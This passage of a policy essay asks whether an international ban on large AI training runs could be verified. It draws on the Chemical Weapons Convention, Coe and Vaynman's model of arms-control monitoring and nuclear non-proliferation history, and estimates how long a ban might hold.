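Better voting rules probably wouldn't get states to request challenge inspections. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, China or the United States could block one. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also from MIRI, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and would let a majority of a 15-member council approve one. The Chemical Weapons Convention is already more permissive than either draft. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its 41-member council votes within 12 hours to stop it,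 yet states still don't request them.

Inspections seem to have reduced the scale of cheating. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons industry under a treaty without inspectors, while the known violations of the chemical weapons treaty, which has had inspectors since 1997, involve far smaller amounts than the stocks that members destroyed. Limiting the scale helps with chemical weapons because the harm they can do grows with the amount. It would help less with AI if one hidden model could do as much damage as a hundred.

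### Why governments refuse to be watched

Countries can't always prevent cheating by agreeing to thorough inspections, because proving compliance can conflict with protecting their security. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses a mathematical model to show when this conflict rules out such an agreement.

In their model, one country could arm in secret and another wants assurance that it won't. The first country stays honest if it stands to lose more by getting caught than it can expect to gain. Leaving out the lower weight that the model gives to future payoffs, the condition for each period is

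(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that the secret work succeeds in that period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects work that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement creates, which is the most the cheat can lose if it collapses. G is the gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying.

Suppose λ is 5 percent, S is 10 points and k is 1 point. Monitoring then has to detect the work 16 percent of the time if the weapon is worth 60 points, 37 percent if it is worth 100, and 89 percent if it is worth 200. This is why Coe and Vaynman think a limit of zero nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred. The first bomb changes the balance of power much more than the next one does. An AI ban would also set a limit of zero, and governments may value the banned AI more than any bomb.

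More frequent inspections help because a cheating country can do less work between them. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether a country was cheating, two countries could always agree on enough monitoring, however tempting the weapon was. But inspections also reveal other things, and with enough monitoring the inspecting country would learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If preventing cheating takes that much monitoring, no agreement is possible.

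Iraq had stopped its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and American officials took this as proof that it was hiding weapons. Iraq had security reasons to keep inspectors out, because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. A government that turned inspectors away from a data centre might be cheating, or it might be protecting its codebreakers.

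Some agreements avoided inspections that would expose too many military secrets. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without any inspections, since battleships took years to build and spies could see them under construction. Talks about armies and aircraft failed, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few weapons it had. In the 1980s American negotiators first asked to inspect Soviet missile sites anywhere at any time, then realised that they couldn't accept the same inspections at home. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used narrower inspections, including a sensor at one factory that could detect banned missiles without revealing the design of the others.

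Coe and Vaynman say the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but their evidence is a small set of case histories. The cases show convincingly that this problem can prevent agreements, but not that it is always the main reason they fail.

### When the problem applies to AI

The problem is mild where rivals can check from outside, or where the site holds few other secrets. Satellites can find very large data centres, and Scher notes that arms treaties from the 1970s on forbade members to interfere with each other's satellites and other monitoring. Counting chips in a commercial data centre would also expose fairly little. Governments would be much less willing to accept inspectors checking what the chips were computing, and least willing in military and intelligence data centres, where nearly everything is secret. Coe and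 Vaynman expect secretive governments to resist more, because inspectors there would learn things that a free press publishes elsewhere. China would therefore have more to lose than the United States from the same inspection.

Some nuclear examples apply well to AI. Uranium enrichment takes large plants and a long time, so inspectors can watch it without entering many military bases. Turning the enriched uranium into a bomb is quick, small-scale work that looks like ordinary explosives testing. Large AI training runs are like enrichment, and research on better methods is like bomb design. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included close monitoring of the country's nuclear plants but left out the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. An AI agreement may similarly have to leave some research unmonitored.

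Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, are more pessimistic. They compared 24 military technologies by whether others could tell military from civilian uses and how widely each had spread through armies and economies. Agreements had the worst prospects when the two uses looked alike and the technology was widespread, as with cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology. The Biological Weapons Convention was the only treaty in this group, and nobody can verify compliance with it. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join the group.

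Coe and Vaynman's forecast concerns military uses of AI. A cap on all large training runs would stop both military and civilian AI, so nobody would need to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1930s, when governments could have made limits on armies easy to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, though the economic cost might have been too high. AI is still much easier to give up than cars were, but the difference shrinks every year.

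| | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical footprint | Reactors and enrichment plants | A laboratory or small factory | A chemical plant | Thousands of chips to train a frontier model, few to run it |
| Suppliers | A few dozen countries and a black market | Thousands of companies | Thousands of companies | A handful of companies for the best chips |
| Copying | Each bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium | Germs multiply | Each batch needs making | Quick and cheap once a model exists |
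| Civilian value | Mainly electricity | Medicine and farming | Most of industry | Already wide, and growing |
| Harm from one violation | A destroyed city or a nuclear war | From a few deaths to a pandemic | Usually tens to thousands of deaths | Unknown, possibly everyone |

Before anyone trains the forbidden system, AI looks more like nuclear weapons than like the other two, and its supply chain is even narrower. After training, it looks more like a biological weapon, so a ban that works only after that point would have the biological treaty's problems. The nuclear comparison therefore helps only if inspectors stop the training.

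Even then, the comparison has a serious weakness. The compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls several-fold each year, whereas a simple uranium bomb needs about as much uranium now as it did in 1970. AI inspectors would have to lower their compute threshold every year to keep restricting the same level of ability, which nuclear inspectors have never had to do with uranium.

### Slowing the spread and reaching zero

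A few bans have eliminated all the weapons they covered, at least for a time. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their land-based intermediate-range missiles by 1991, but in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a new one, and in 2019 it left the treaty. The members of the chemical weapons treaty have destroyed all the weapons they declared, but some had others they didn't declare. The most complete success may be the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, which no country is known to have broken. Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1966 American intelligence assessment that a programme of orbital bombs would be extremely difficult to conceal. Both superpowers also had missiles that did the job better, so they gave up little. A country that gave up superintelligence would lose a much larger advantage, and no existing weapon would make up for it.

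The nuclear treaty only slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but that has been very valuable. According to Knox and Squassoni (2021), President John Kennedy warned in 1963 of as many as 25 new nuclear states within a decade, while the Pentagon expected eight. If Kennedy's worst case had come true, 29 countries would have had the bomb, making 406 pairs that could fight a nuclear war, compared with 36 pairs among today's nine. Most of those pairs wouldn't have been enemies, but there would have been more hostile pairs than there are now. According to an article on Bunk, an American history website, the CIA thought ten more countries might go nuclear after India's first test in 1974, but only three did. The number of warheads also fell, from more than 60,000 in 1986, according to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons*, to about a fifth of that now.

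Slowing the spread of AI could also be valuable, since the proposed halt is meant to be temporary. Four countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the treaty took effect: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. That is one every 14 years. If new builders of a forbidden AI appeared at the same steady rate, the chance of none in t years would be

e^(−t/14)

or 70 percent for five years, 49 percent for ten and 24 percent for twenty. At the eight new states per decade that the Pentagon's figure would imply, the chance of five clean years would have been only 2 percent. So a ban no better than the nuclear one could be well worth having if five years of safety research were enough. It would be a poor bet if researchers needed twenty.

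The nuclear rate may be too optimistic for the next few years. According to War on the Rocks, the great powers have little appetite for new arms control. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026, and in May the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third consecutive time. But far fewer countries would be able to break an AI ban at the start. Three of the four countries that got the bomb after 1970 had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty when they built it, so getting every capable country to join an AI ban would matter at least as much as catching members who cheat.

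The value of slowing a weapon's spread also depends on how much harm one violation would do. The world has lived with North Korea's bomb for twenty years because other countries can deter its use. MIRI's annotated draft treats a single superintelligence as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. If that is right, a ban is useful only for delaying the first violation, since later ones would hardly matter. If early systems are less dangerous than that, or if other countries can contain them, preventing each violation would be useful, as it has been with nuclear weapons.
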